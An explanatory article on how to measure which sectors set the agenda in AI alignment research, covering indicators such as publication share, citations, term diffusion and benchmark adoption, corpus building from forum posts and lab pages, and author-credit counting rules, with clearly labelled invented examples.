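# Measuring who sets the agenda in AI alignment research: coined terms, citations, benchmarks and publication counts

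## What setting a research agenda means and what can be counted

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Current work includes training models on human preferences, testing how they behave and monitoring them. Alignment is narrower than "AI safety". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "safety" for all efforts to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and government standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem at the core of those efforts.

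Alignment researchers work mainly in three sectors: universities, nonprofits and frontier labs, which are companies that train the most capable AI models. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) has worked on the foundations of safe AI at UC Berkeley since 2016, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a frontier lab. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do research, and a study should count them separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes all four organisations in the list from which it draws its AI safety papers.

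People disagree about which sector leads. Counting can help, but only once "leading" has a definition.

### From newspapers to research

The phrase "agenda-setting" comes from the study of mass communication. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested the political scientist Bernard Cohen's idea that the press often fails to change what people think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues. Over the same weeks, they coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that served the town. The emphasis on each issue in major news items correlated with the voters' emphasis at +0.967, but apparently over only five issues, and a very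 high correlation is easier to reach with so few.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation does not prove influence. They argued that the media probably did influence voters, because few voters ever meet a presidential candidate and they had hardly any other way to follow the campaign. It also seemed unlikely that the voters had influenced the media, since five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill.

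Neither argument applies to science. Alignment researchers can test a new model for themselves, and two groups may start on the same problem in the same month because both saw the same model misbehave. Researchers in every sector also read one another's work, write papers together and change jobs, so influence can run in any direction. Agenda-setting in research therefore has to be defined counterfactually, as causing other researchers to work on a problem, or adopt a framing of it, that they would not otherwise have chosen.

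Cohen's distinction does apply to research. A university group that writes a paper to refute a lab's account of some failure disagrees with the lab but has still taken its research problem from the lab.

The counterfactual also distinguishes setting an agenda from writing one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an agenda in the everyday sense, a list of research problems with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at Anthropic, OpenAI, UC Berkeley and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The contributors have set an agenda if the list leads researchers to drop other plans and work on its priorities, but not if it mostly records what their colleagues were already doing.

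Some agenda-setting leaves little trace in publications. According to the *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024), participants repeatedly raised the way industry and government frame problems and steer academics through funding. This is one side's account, because the organisers invited nobody from industry or government so that people could speak freely. When a lab funds a university project, publication counts still credit the paper to the university. Problems that nobody takes up are even harder to count. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, warns that once a few institutions build the main research infrastructure, work outside their agenda becomes slower, less visible and harder to fund. Paper counts omit any work that researchers abandon for those reasons.

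### Volume, origin and uptake

People arguing over who leads often conflate volume (how much a sector produces), origin (where ideas start) and uptake (whose ideas other people adopt).

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used headcounts to estimate whether academics in neighbouring fields contributed as much to AI safety as the small community that worked on it explicitly. The forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. The estimate began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, reduced that number using guesses about how much of their work was relevant, and then treated each remaining unit of work as 80% less effective than explicit safety work. Even so, it found that academia's contribution was at least on the same order. One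 commenter replied that the explicit safety community did something like 70% of the work when weighted by value, which would require a much larger discount. The author agreed that value weights were better and said that headcount had been relatively easy to get. They disagreed about the value of each person's work, which a headcount doesn't measure.

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar complaint about studies of large technology companies. It argues that earlier researchers measured how common an idea was in a group's papers and treated that as influence. It instead measures spread, by how often a phrase in a cited paper's abstract reappears in the abstract of the paper that cites it. The phrases that spread most readily were divided about equally among company papers, academic papers and joint papers, and the paper concludes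 that talk of Big Tech domination is oversimplified. Its data cover AI as a whole, so the result is weak evidence about alignment in particular. The method also can't easily show cause, because two papers on one topic will share vocabulary even if neither author got the topic from the other.

The person who originates an idea may also have no influence on its uptake. Martin (1996), in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, distinguishes a publication's importance, the influence it would have if scientists communicated perfectly, from its impact, the influence it actually has. A forum post that describes a problem five years early may have great importance and no impact. If a lab rediscovers the problem without having seen the post, the post's author has priority but did not set the lab's agenda. Conversely, Martin notes that a mistaken paper can have a large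 impact by stimulating other work.

### Counting something nobody can observe

Bibliometrics is the use of statistics to study publications. ECOOM, a Flemish centre that monitors research, credits the word to Pritchard, whose 1969 definition covered books "and other media of communication". That is broad enough to include the forum posts and company web pages where some alignment work appears. ECOOM insists that bibliometrics should complement expert judgement and not replace it.

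Besides counting papers, researchers can track results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or data with a scoring rule, used to compare models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, combined these results with publication data. Its report credits benchmarks with spurring work in several areas of AI, and gives ImageNet, a Stanford image-recognition project, as its most prominent example of measurement reaching policymakers. Benchmarks matter for agenda-setting because the people who build one decide what counts as progress on it.

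None of this is a direct count of influence. An indicator is a countable quantity that stands for something that can't be counted directly, which social scientists call a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status. Researchers can't observe it, so they often use income as a proxy, but income leaves out wealth, education and occupation.

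Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what its users say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that researchers must investigate it whenever no criterion fully defines the quality being measured. Influence on a research agenda has no such criterion, because there is no complete record of who influenced whom to check a count against.

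Martin's term for publication and citation counts is "partial indicators": they reflect contributions to science, and they also reflect promotion rules, an author's visibility and the publishing habits of an employer. Martin adds that one cannot assume these other factors are small, or that they cancel out in a large sample. A simple model shows why this matters when comparing sectors. Put influence and the count on the same scale, and write the count for sector $s$ as

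$$c_s = I_s + b_s + \epsilon_s$$

where $I_s$ is the sector's true influence, $b_s$ is a distortion peculiar to that sector and $\epsilon_s$ is random error. Collecting more documents shrinks $\epsilon_s$ and does nothing to $b_s$. If labs put many findings on their own websites and a study counts only conference papers, $b_s$ is negative for labs however many conferences the study covers. Jacobs and Wallach give a homelier case. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging any number of profiles will still exaggerate the difference between them.

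Four indicators recur in arguments about alignment research:

- Publication share is the fraction of a field's papers that a study credits to one sector, and it comes nearest to volume.
- Citation of the concept-introducing paper, the paper that a stated rule picks out as the source of an idea, comes nearest to origin, or at least to the origin that later authors acknowledge.
- Term diffusion is the spread of a coined term from its first users to other authors and sectors, and it comes nearest to uptake, although the first use also gives a clue to origin.
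- Benchmark adoption share is the fraction of all recorded uses of benchmarks that go to benchmarks made by one sector, and it comes nearest to uptake.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit notices that when one AI agent passes a job to another, the limits the user set tend to get lost. She describes the problem in a forum post and calls it "handover loss". Eight months later, a frontier lab releases a benchmark for it, with a paper. Over the next two years, researchers publish 100 more papers on the problem. For simplicity, each of these papers comes from a single sector.

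| Indicator | Count | Sector it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Publication share | 68 papers from universities, 20 from labs, 12 from nonprofits | Universities |
| Citation of the concept-introducing paper | 61 papers cite the lab's paper, 14 cite the forum post, 25 cite neither | The lab if the rule admits only formal papers; if it admits forum posts, the nonprofit, with few citations |
| Term diffusion | 83 papers use the name "handover loss" | The nonprofit |
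| Benchmark adoption share | 63 of 70 recorded benchmark uses go to the lab's benchmark | The lab |

Someone could use only accurate numbers to argue that universities lead this topic, or that labs or nonprofits do. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests don't agree as expected, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the problem is in one test, the other or the construct. Here much of the problem is in the construct, because "leading" covers volume, origin and uptake, and the sectors differ on them.

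Even together, the four counts cannot show whether the forum post led the lab to build the benchmark. If the lab's team built it because they had read the post, the nonprofit set the lab's agenda and, through the lab, the agenda of many university groups. If the lab already had the benchmark half finished under another name and borrowed "handover loss" for the final draft, the nonprofit only supplied a label for work the lab would have done anyway. The table would look the same in either case. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as dated drafts, acknowledgements or interviews with the people who built the benchmark.

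### Writing the claim down first

Analysts can easily find an indicator that suits a given conclusion, so before counting anything they should write down the claim they are testing, the period, the sectors and the result that would refute the claim.

Navaie used a similar approach to measure how often alignment papers meet certain standards of evidence. The registered protocol specifies a random sample of at least 30 papers across four sub-areas, five yes-or-no markers, a rule for coding them and a second coder. In a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone, none cited an independent check of its central claim, with a 95% confidence interval of up to 27.8%. Navaie set the markers in advance, so the zero can't be the result of tightening a definition afterwards. But Navaie also expected the gap, which is a good reason to wait for the second coder before relying on the figure.

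Sectors need to be defined as carefully as markers. In the 2020 forum post, perhaps a third of explicit safety work took place at universities, but the author counted it as non-academic to avoid counting it twice. That was reasonable for comparing a movement with everyone else, but in a comparison of universities and nonprofits it would exclude much of the universities' most relevant work. The rule for assigning papers to sectors therefore has to be set before the count.

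The claim "Frontier labs lead alignment research" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that from January 2023 to December 2025, university alignment papers relied mainly on benchmarks that frontier labs made. Benchmarks that universities and labs built together are counted separately. The claim is false if half or fewer of the recorded benchmark uses in those papers are of benchmarks that labs built alone.

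## Building a corpus that includes forum posts and lab web pages

Before testing a claim about university alignment papers, an analyst has to decide which papers are about alignment and where to look for them. These decisions determine the corpus, the set of documents the analyst counts, and either one can favour one sector.

### Drawing the field's boundary

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs an online almanac of trends in AI research. It had to write its own definition of AI safety research because the field has no authoritative journal, no category in the leading repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs. The definition covers research on making AI systems do what their makers intend in real use, with few harmful side effects. CSET staff labelled articles using drafts of the definition, and ETO revised it over several rounds.

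To apply the definition to far more articles than people could read, ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for guessing whether an article is about safety. It kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles they flagged were about safety. It used these guesses as labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database.

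ETO calls the results estimates and the definition "broad by design". The definition includes explainability, bias and robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious), so the totals include many researchers who wouldn't say they work on alignment. It normally leaves out research agendas and is less likely to include articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. This is reasonable for tracking technical output, but a study of agenda-setting that used the same definition would miss some of the documents most likely to set an agenda.

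Robustness is the hardest topic to place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 69,290 papers and puts the robustness of narrow image models in a separate reliability class, noting that researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety claim such work. If universities write most of the robustness papers, including or excluding this one topic could shift their measured share of the field more than several years of real change would.

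Keyword searches are easier to repeat than classifiers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, in November 2023. A paper had to contain an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a system's life cycle, such as "design" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read these and kept 383, about one in seven.

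The largest group among the 383 dealt with noise and outliers in data, which is not what most alignment researchers work on. A keyword search also misses people who work on the same problem under another name. This is a serious fault in a study of how terms spread, because the search finds researchers only after they have adopted the term.

Someone who knows the field can find those papers by listing labs and authors by hand, but the results then depend partly on whom they include. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* extended an existing corpus with papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors. This method may be adequate for comparing safety with ethics research, but it would be a poor way to compare sectors, because each sector's share would depend heavily on which organisations were on the list.

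Lists of individual papers can have the same fault, though it is less obvious. A commenter discussing the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an early list of safety papers, warned that judging papers by their motivation could lead the compilers to rely on an organisation's branding. The commenter argued that if papers by Wong and Cohen did not belong, about half of the DeepMind papers should be removed too, because their topics were almost identical.

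Large language models have made it easier to combine citation searches with reading and classifying papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to read the roughly 3,000 that Claude confidently classed as safety. The author says this favours work connected to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts.

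The best way to compare sectors is probably to have a person or a model apply a written definition to the text alone, with authors' names and employers hidden. The analyst should then repeat the count with a different boundary, for example by including robustness research in one count and excluding it from the other. If the leading sector changes, the result depends on where the boundary is drawn.

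### Where the work appears and which databases hold it

Alignment researchers publish in conference proceedings and on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers posted before or without peer review). They also write on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research. Labs publish findings on their own web pages and issue system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and risks.

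Three large databases cover parts of this. The table shows what their own rules and descriptions imply for 2026.

| Where the work appears | OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference proceedings | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| arXiv | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment Forum and LessWrong | No regular route | No regular route | Patchy |
| Lab web pages | Only with a copy on arXiv or in another source it harvests | Possibly, if there is a PDF | Patchy |
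| System cards | Only with a copy on arXiv or in another source it harvests | Possibly, if there is a PDF | Patchy, with a 5 MB limit per file |

OpenAlex is a free catalogue of more than 320 million works. According to its page *Getting indexed*, publications enter through indexes and repositories that OpenAlex already harvests, such as Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers called DOIs. OpenAlex's *Overview* says that nearly all arXiv records can become works, while records from noisier sources must meet stricter criteria. Forum posts rarely have DOIs or appear in repositories.

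Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, reported that OpenAlex omitted papers on company websites and contained none from Anthropic. They collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites themselves, and counted 62 papers for Anthropic after dividing the credit for joint work. Anthropic's researchers also post on arXiv, so some of the missing papers were probably in OpenAlex without a link to the company. An analyst should therefore search OpenAlex by title before adding a paper. Strauss and colleagues still left out system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's website.

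Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, draws on a wider range of sources. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 50, including arXiv, publishers and the institute's own web crawler. Price (2025), in *Research Paper (Preprint): The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, records an updated version from April 2025. The crawler might find a PDF on a lab's site, but the system extracts text from PDFs, so it is poorly suited to posts that exist only as web pages.

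Google Scholar searches the web for papers, but its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles. A forum that mixes research with general discussion doesn't obviously qualify, nor does a lab site full of product news. Google Scholar has still listed some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a few under the wrong title. One search restricted to that site returned about 48 results, but Google warns that such totals are rough estimates and a poor guide to coverage. It recommends searching for several dozen titles instead, a test analysts can run on all three databases.

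### A combined corpus from 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, put papers and posts in one corpus. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal sites, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. Wiki entries, transcripts, newsletter summaries, reports and books brought the total to 6,062 documents, of which fewer than one in eight came from arXiv. They also gathered more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline.

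Their analysis concentrated on arXiv and the Alignment Forum, where annual output grew from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. When they grouped the items by text similarity, theoretical research was mostly on the forum and applied research mostly on arXiv. A corpus of papers alone would therefore have undercounted theory and whichever sector produced it. Forum posts can be hard to assign to a sector, however, because their authors can be anonymous. "Diffractor", for example, wrote 44 items in the most theoretical group, and an analyst could only record that person's sector as unknown.

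The team's first data also showed a false decline in alignment papers on arXiv. The number fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, as if researchers were replacing papers with posts. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the study, explains that many of the reading lists used to build the corpus dated from 2020 or earlier. The team trained a classifier to distinguish its 707 papers from other papers cited in them, then ran it on arXiv's AI section. This added 4,621 papers, and the expanded data showed a steep rise.

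The classifier was imprecise. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning it ranked a random alignment paper above a random paper from the cited group 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The added papers outnumbered the hand-picked ones by more than six to one, so the size of the rise depends heavily on this classifier and the cut-off the team chose. The false decline is still the more useful lesson for anyone starting from an old reading list.

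### Why citations to posts go missing

Adding a post to the corpus doesn't guarantee that its citations will be counted. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, OpenAlex matches each reference to a work it already holds, by DOI if there is one and otherwise, less reliably, by other details. It drops references to works it doesn't hold, so a post missing from OpenAlex will show no citations there even if 50 papers cite it.

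Missing metadata is one reason Google Scholar can miss forum posts and lab web pages. It looks for tags in a page's code that give the title, author and date, and without them it has to infer these details from the layout. Adding tags can be enough, and at least one independent writer got a personal site into Google Scholar with a few lines of code. Fenner (2023) observes that bloggers have far fewer resources than journals, so collecting metadata has to be as easy as possible for them.

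Authors also have no standard way to cite a post. LessWrong users have asked for a tool that generates citations, but it could not always supply a real name because some posts carry only a username. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists "Alignment Forum" as the author of a post it cites about inner and outer misalignment. Semantic Scholar links references by comparing titles and authors, so a reference like that is harder to match even if the post is in the database.

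Kirchner and colleagues knew the forums well, but their reference list has the same problem. Some entries give a post's full address, and others give only its title, the forum's name and a year. The list dates the announcement of the Alignment Forum to 2022, although the paper gives 2018 as the year the forum opened. Several addresses break across lines, so software that extracts the text from the PDF puts spaces in the middle of them.

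Articles and books do cite blog posts, and these citations can be recovered. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, found more than 800 articles and books in Scopus that cited blog posts from the London School of Economics (LSE). Software collected the addresses of the cited posts, and sorting them alphabetically showed which posts were cited repeatedly, including one from 2011 with six citations by different authors. Some researchers cited a post even when a journal article was available, because the post added detail or had come out much sooner. A count that treats the post and the article as separate works will divide the citations between them.

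### Recovering posts and merging versions

To find forum posts and lab web pages to add, the analyst starts with the reference lists of the papers already in the corpus. The analyst extracts the lists as text, removes stray spaces from web addresses, and searches for forum and lab addresses. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, each post's address contains a 17-character code that is the same on both sites, so matching the code finds citations to either copy. The analyst then searches for names such as "Alignment Forum" to find references without a web address.

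To find posts that papers don't cite, an analyst can download the forums. *lesswrong 260509*, a 2026 dataset, holds 45,933 LessWrong posts and 906,338 comments collected through the site's public interface. It leaves out short-form posts, where an idea might first appear. Most LessWrong posts are not alignment research, so the analyst has to select posts by the same criteria as papers.

Next, the analyst merges each post with any later paper that reports the same work. Google Scholar already groups preprints with their published versions, and *PreprintResolver* (2023) uses several databases to find the published version of an arXiv preprint. Posts are harder to match with papers because the title often changes. The Kirchner study's two titles share little beyond the phrase "AI alignment research", and the clearest link between the versions is a note in the post asking readers to cite the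 paper. Comparing authors, text and such notes works better than comparing titles.

Merging different works is worse than leaving duplicates unmerged. In *Help*, a discussion among OpenAlex users, someone reported that the record for a review contained some of the metadata of the preprint it reviewed. A study of agenda-setting should merge documents only when the same people present substantially the same work. In the invented "handover loss" example, the nonprofit's forum post and the lab's later benchmark paper must stay separate because the study is trying to measure the link between them.

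A record that merges a forum post with a later paper should keep the post's date. Researchers often share interpretability work on forums first, and a group that posts in January and publishes in September can otherwise appear to follow a rival whose preprint came out in May. The earlier date applies only to what the post contained, so an experiment that first appears in the paper is dated September. The record should also include each author's employer on both dates, because people change sectors between a post and a paper.

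The analyst should then save a dated copy of every page. Authors can edit posts after publication and labs can reorganise their websites, and either would make the count hard for others to check. An archived copy from the time of publication is also better evidence of a post's original wording than the live page.

Finally, the analyst checks a random sample of papers by hand, reading every reference, to estimate how many the search missed.

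### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. An analyst has 400 papers about monitoring AI agents, with 16,000 references in total. For simplicity, each document belongs to one sector. The search finds 520 references to forum posts and lab pages, which lead to 240 different documents. Sixty are off topic. Another 30 are earlier versions of papers already in the corpus, so the analyst merges them with those papers. The remaining 150 are new.

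| Sector | Papers only | With posts and lab pages |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 260 (65%) | 275 (50%) |
| Frontier labs | 90 (22.5%) | 135 (24.5%) |
| Nonprofits | 50 (12.5%) | 140 (25.5%) |
| Total | 400 | 550 |

The nonprofits' share doubles and they move from last place to second, although nobody has done any new research.

To estimate what is still missing, the analyst reads the reference lists of 40 randomly chosen papers. They contain $H = 65$ references to forum posts and lab pages, and the search had found $h = 52$ of these. With $F = 520$ references found in the whole corpus, the estimated true number is

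$$\hat{N} = \frac{F}{h/H} = \frac{520}{52/65} = 650,$$

so the search has probably missed about 130. A sample this small leaves a lot of room for error. The 95% interval for the search's success rate runs from about 69% to 88%, which puts the true number between roughly 590 and 760. Even that range is probably too narrow, since an author who writes one untidy reference tends to write several.

A missing reference doesn't always mean a missing document, because many will point to posts that the search found through other papers. But the analyst can look at the 13 missing references in the sample, and if 10 of them point to nonprofits' posts, the 25.5% is probably still too low. The check can't detect posts that no paper in the corpus cites, so finding those requires the forum download.

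### Work that labs keep internal

A search cannot find research that was never published. Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. They add that only the labs hold records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Outsiders cannot count the research that labs do with this material unless the labs release it. University researchers who work with a lab may also need its approval to publish, so some of their work can go unpublished too.

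Researchers in any sector, not only those at labs, might withhold a finding because it could do harm if it spread. Kirchner and colleagues warned that some important topics might have no documentation at all because of such "infohazards".

Unpublished work lowers a lab's publication count and makes claims about who had an idea first especially uncertain. If a lab studied a failure for a year before an outsider described it on a forum, the outsider's post will appear in the corpus as the first use. That is correct as a record of first public use, but it can't show who had the idea first. Measures of uptake are less affected, because most researchers cannot adopt an idea they have never seen. The exceptions are people who hear about it privately or take it with them to a new job.

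## Counting publications by sector

With the corpus fixed, an analyst can work out each sector's publication share. If $w_{ps}$ is the credit that paper $p$ earns for sector $s$, that sector's share is

$$P_s = \frac{\sum_p w_{ps}}{\sum_p \sum_k w_{pk}},$$

where $k$ runs over all the sectors. The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is choosing $w_{ps}$, because alignment papers often have authors from several sectors, and the choice can change which sector comes first.

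### One paper under eight rules

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a judge who has not read a story answers questions about it more accurately after two AI models argue for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% with no help.

The paper's ten authors list six organisations. Four authors are at University College London (UCL). Two list only Anthropic, and two list Anthropic and a nonprofit (Redwood Research for one, FAR AI for the other). One lists only MATS, a nonprofit fellowship programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors. The last lists MATS and Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company that is not a frontier lab. The table splits an author's credit equally when the author lists two organisations.

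| Rule | University | Frontier lab | Nonprofit | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any author, full credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three joint first authors | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Last author | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lead organisation, with fellowship programmes as hosts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Fractional, by author and position | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
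| Fractional, by organisation | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The first-author rule favours universities because the paper's first author is a UCL researcher. But the first three authors are marked as equal contributors, and two of them list MATS as an affiliation, so dividing the credit among the three puts nonprofits ahead. The lead-organisation rule depends on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who treats a fellowship programme as the host of its fellows' work would probably choose MATS, while one who goes by the first author would choose UCL.

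Full counting gives every sector on a paper one whole credit, so a paper with authors from four sectors adds four credits to the total. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports the common objection that the parts then add up to more than the number of papers. It also mentions the argument that full counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) argues for fractional counting because full counting gives an unfair advantage to fields with a lot of co-authorship. The same should hold for sectors, so full counting will make labs look larger if their researchers often join other people's projects.

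Fractional counting gives each paper one credit, which can be divided in many ways. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 counting methods, 20 of which divide the credit and take account of author order. The position row in the table uses one of these, harmonic counting, which weights authors by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It halves Anthropic's credit because its authors are listed fifth or later. This weighting makes little sense in AI research, where the last author is often the senior person on the project.

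Gauffriau also cites a sample of 99 bibliometric studies and reports that the choice of counting method could have affected the results of two thirds of them. Many studies, Gauffriau adds, never justify their choice. For comparing sectors, fractional counting by author is probably the best default, since the shares add up to 100% and no single author determines the result. The analyst should also report the any-author share. If a sector's any-author share is much higher than its fractional share, most of its papers are collaborations with other sectors.

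None of these rules records who chose the research problem.

### Fellows, second affiliations and new jobs

The analyst must first sort organisations into sectors. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the organisations behind 20,549 papers from two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They relied mainly on a public registry that assigns each research organisation one of eight types, and counted every type except "Company" as academic. That suits a two-way comparison, but in alignment research it would misclassify Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute as academic. Sorting by hand is slow. Three automatic methods disagreed on 1,842 institutions, and four people needed about 35 hours to resolve the disagreements.

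Yamauchi and Katsurai found that, since about 2012, roughly 80% of papers co-written by companies and academics have had an academic first author. They concluded that academia leads these collaborations. The first author usually does most of the writing, but a company may have proposed the problem.

Fellowships make it even harder to assign papers to a sector. Anthropic announced a Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to start in March 2025. It offered funding for six months of full-time research and a mentor from Anthropic's staff, and aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. The fellows are not Anthropic employees, so a first-author rule would credit their papers to whatever organisation they list, even though Anthropic's mentors choose the research areas and lead the projects. The announcement lists the debate paper among the results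 of earlier collaborations between the program's mentors and outside researchers, and the first-author rule gives Anthropic no credit for that paper.

The best solution is to record fellowships separately. An analyst can then calculate each sector's share three ways, crediting fellows' papers to the organisation on the author line, the host or the mentor's employer, and see whether the leading sector changes.

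Strauss and colleagues counted only one institution per author, choosing one of the 11 organisations in their study if the author listed any of them, and otherwise the first one listed. This rule would raise Anthropic's credit for the debate paper from 0.30 to 0.40 and cut the nonprofits' from 0.25 to 0.10. UCL was not among the 11, so the paper would add nothing to the academic total. Splitting an author's credit equally among their affiliations is also a guess, but it doesn't favour the organisations chosen for the study.

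The affiliations an author lists can also change from one paper to the next. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. John Hughes and Ethan Perez worked on it, and had also worked on the debate paper eight months earlier. On the debate paper, Hughes listed Speechmatics and MATS, and Perez listed Anthropic and FAR AI. On *Looking Inward*, Hughes listed only Speechmatics and Perez only Anthropic. They may have changed roles or just listed fewer affiliations, but either way, if each author is split equally among the affiliations listed, the nonprofits MATS and FAR AI each lose half an author.

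When an author changes employers, the safest rule is to use the affiliation on the paper's earliest public version, unless the paper includes a note that the author did the work elsewhere. Databases do not always follow this rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, takes its affiliations from OpenAlex and states that some are inferred from an author's most recent publications. Such an inference could assign a university's 2023 paper to a lab because the author joined the lab in 2025.

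### A count of 55,794 conference papers

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The share of accepted papers classed this way rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

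The group then searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention, and picked the organisation that seemed to have led the work. Which organisations rank highest depends on the rule used to choose the lead organisation for each paper.

| By lead organisation | By any affiliation |
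|---|---|
| MATS, 48 papers | Google DeepMind, 107 papers |
| Mila, 46 papers | OpenAI, 74 papers |
| Google DeepMind, 42 papers | Anthropic, 51 papers |

Google DeepMind's researchers led 42 papers and appear on another 65 that somebody else led. Counting all 107 papers exaggerates the company's part in the agenda if its researchers mostly joined projects that university groups had already planned. Counting only the 42 understates it if they proposed the topics of the other 65 and mentored the students who did the work.

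The lead-organisation ranking also favours organisations that are not companies, because the researchers deliberately used a looser standard for them. They credited some papers to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, because its members had co-authored or mentored them, but a lone DeepMind co-author did not make DeepMind the lead. They credited fellowship programmes such as MATS as hosts even when a paper named them only in its acknowledgements. Only six papers separate first place from third, so the looser standard could easily explain the order. The researchers say that Anthropic's and DeepMind's numbers would rise significantly if secondary authors counted for them too.

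Calculating sector shares from these figures also requires deciding whether to count Mila as nonprofit or academic, since it is a nonprofit whose professors also hold university posts. That choice moves 46 papers from one sector to the other. The list also covers only part of the field, as about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full texts have a confirmed link to anyone on it. Most of the other 1,700 or so probably come from ordinary university departments, but the published figures don't divide them by sector.

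In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were backed by a safety organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, the figure was 150 of the 954 safety papers that the researchers could retrieve, or 16%. With only nine papers, the 95% interval for the 2019 share is wide, from about 21% to 86%, but all of it is above the 2026 share. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

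The listed organisations and funders backed 30 times as many papers as before, while the number of papers without their backing rose from 4 to 804. These counts could mean that the specialists succeeded in setting the agenda and outsiders took up their problems. They are also consistent with outsiders already moving, for their own reasons, towards topics such as interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models.

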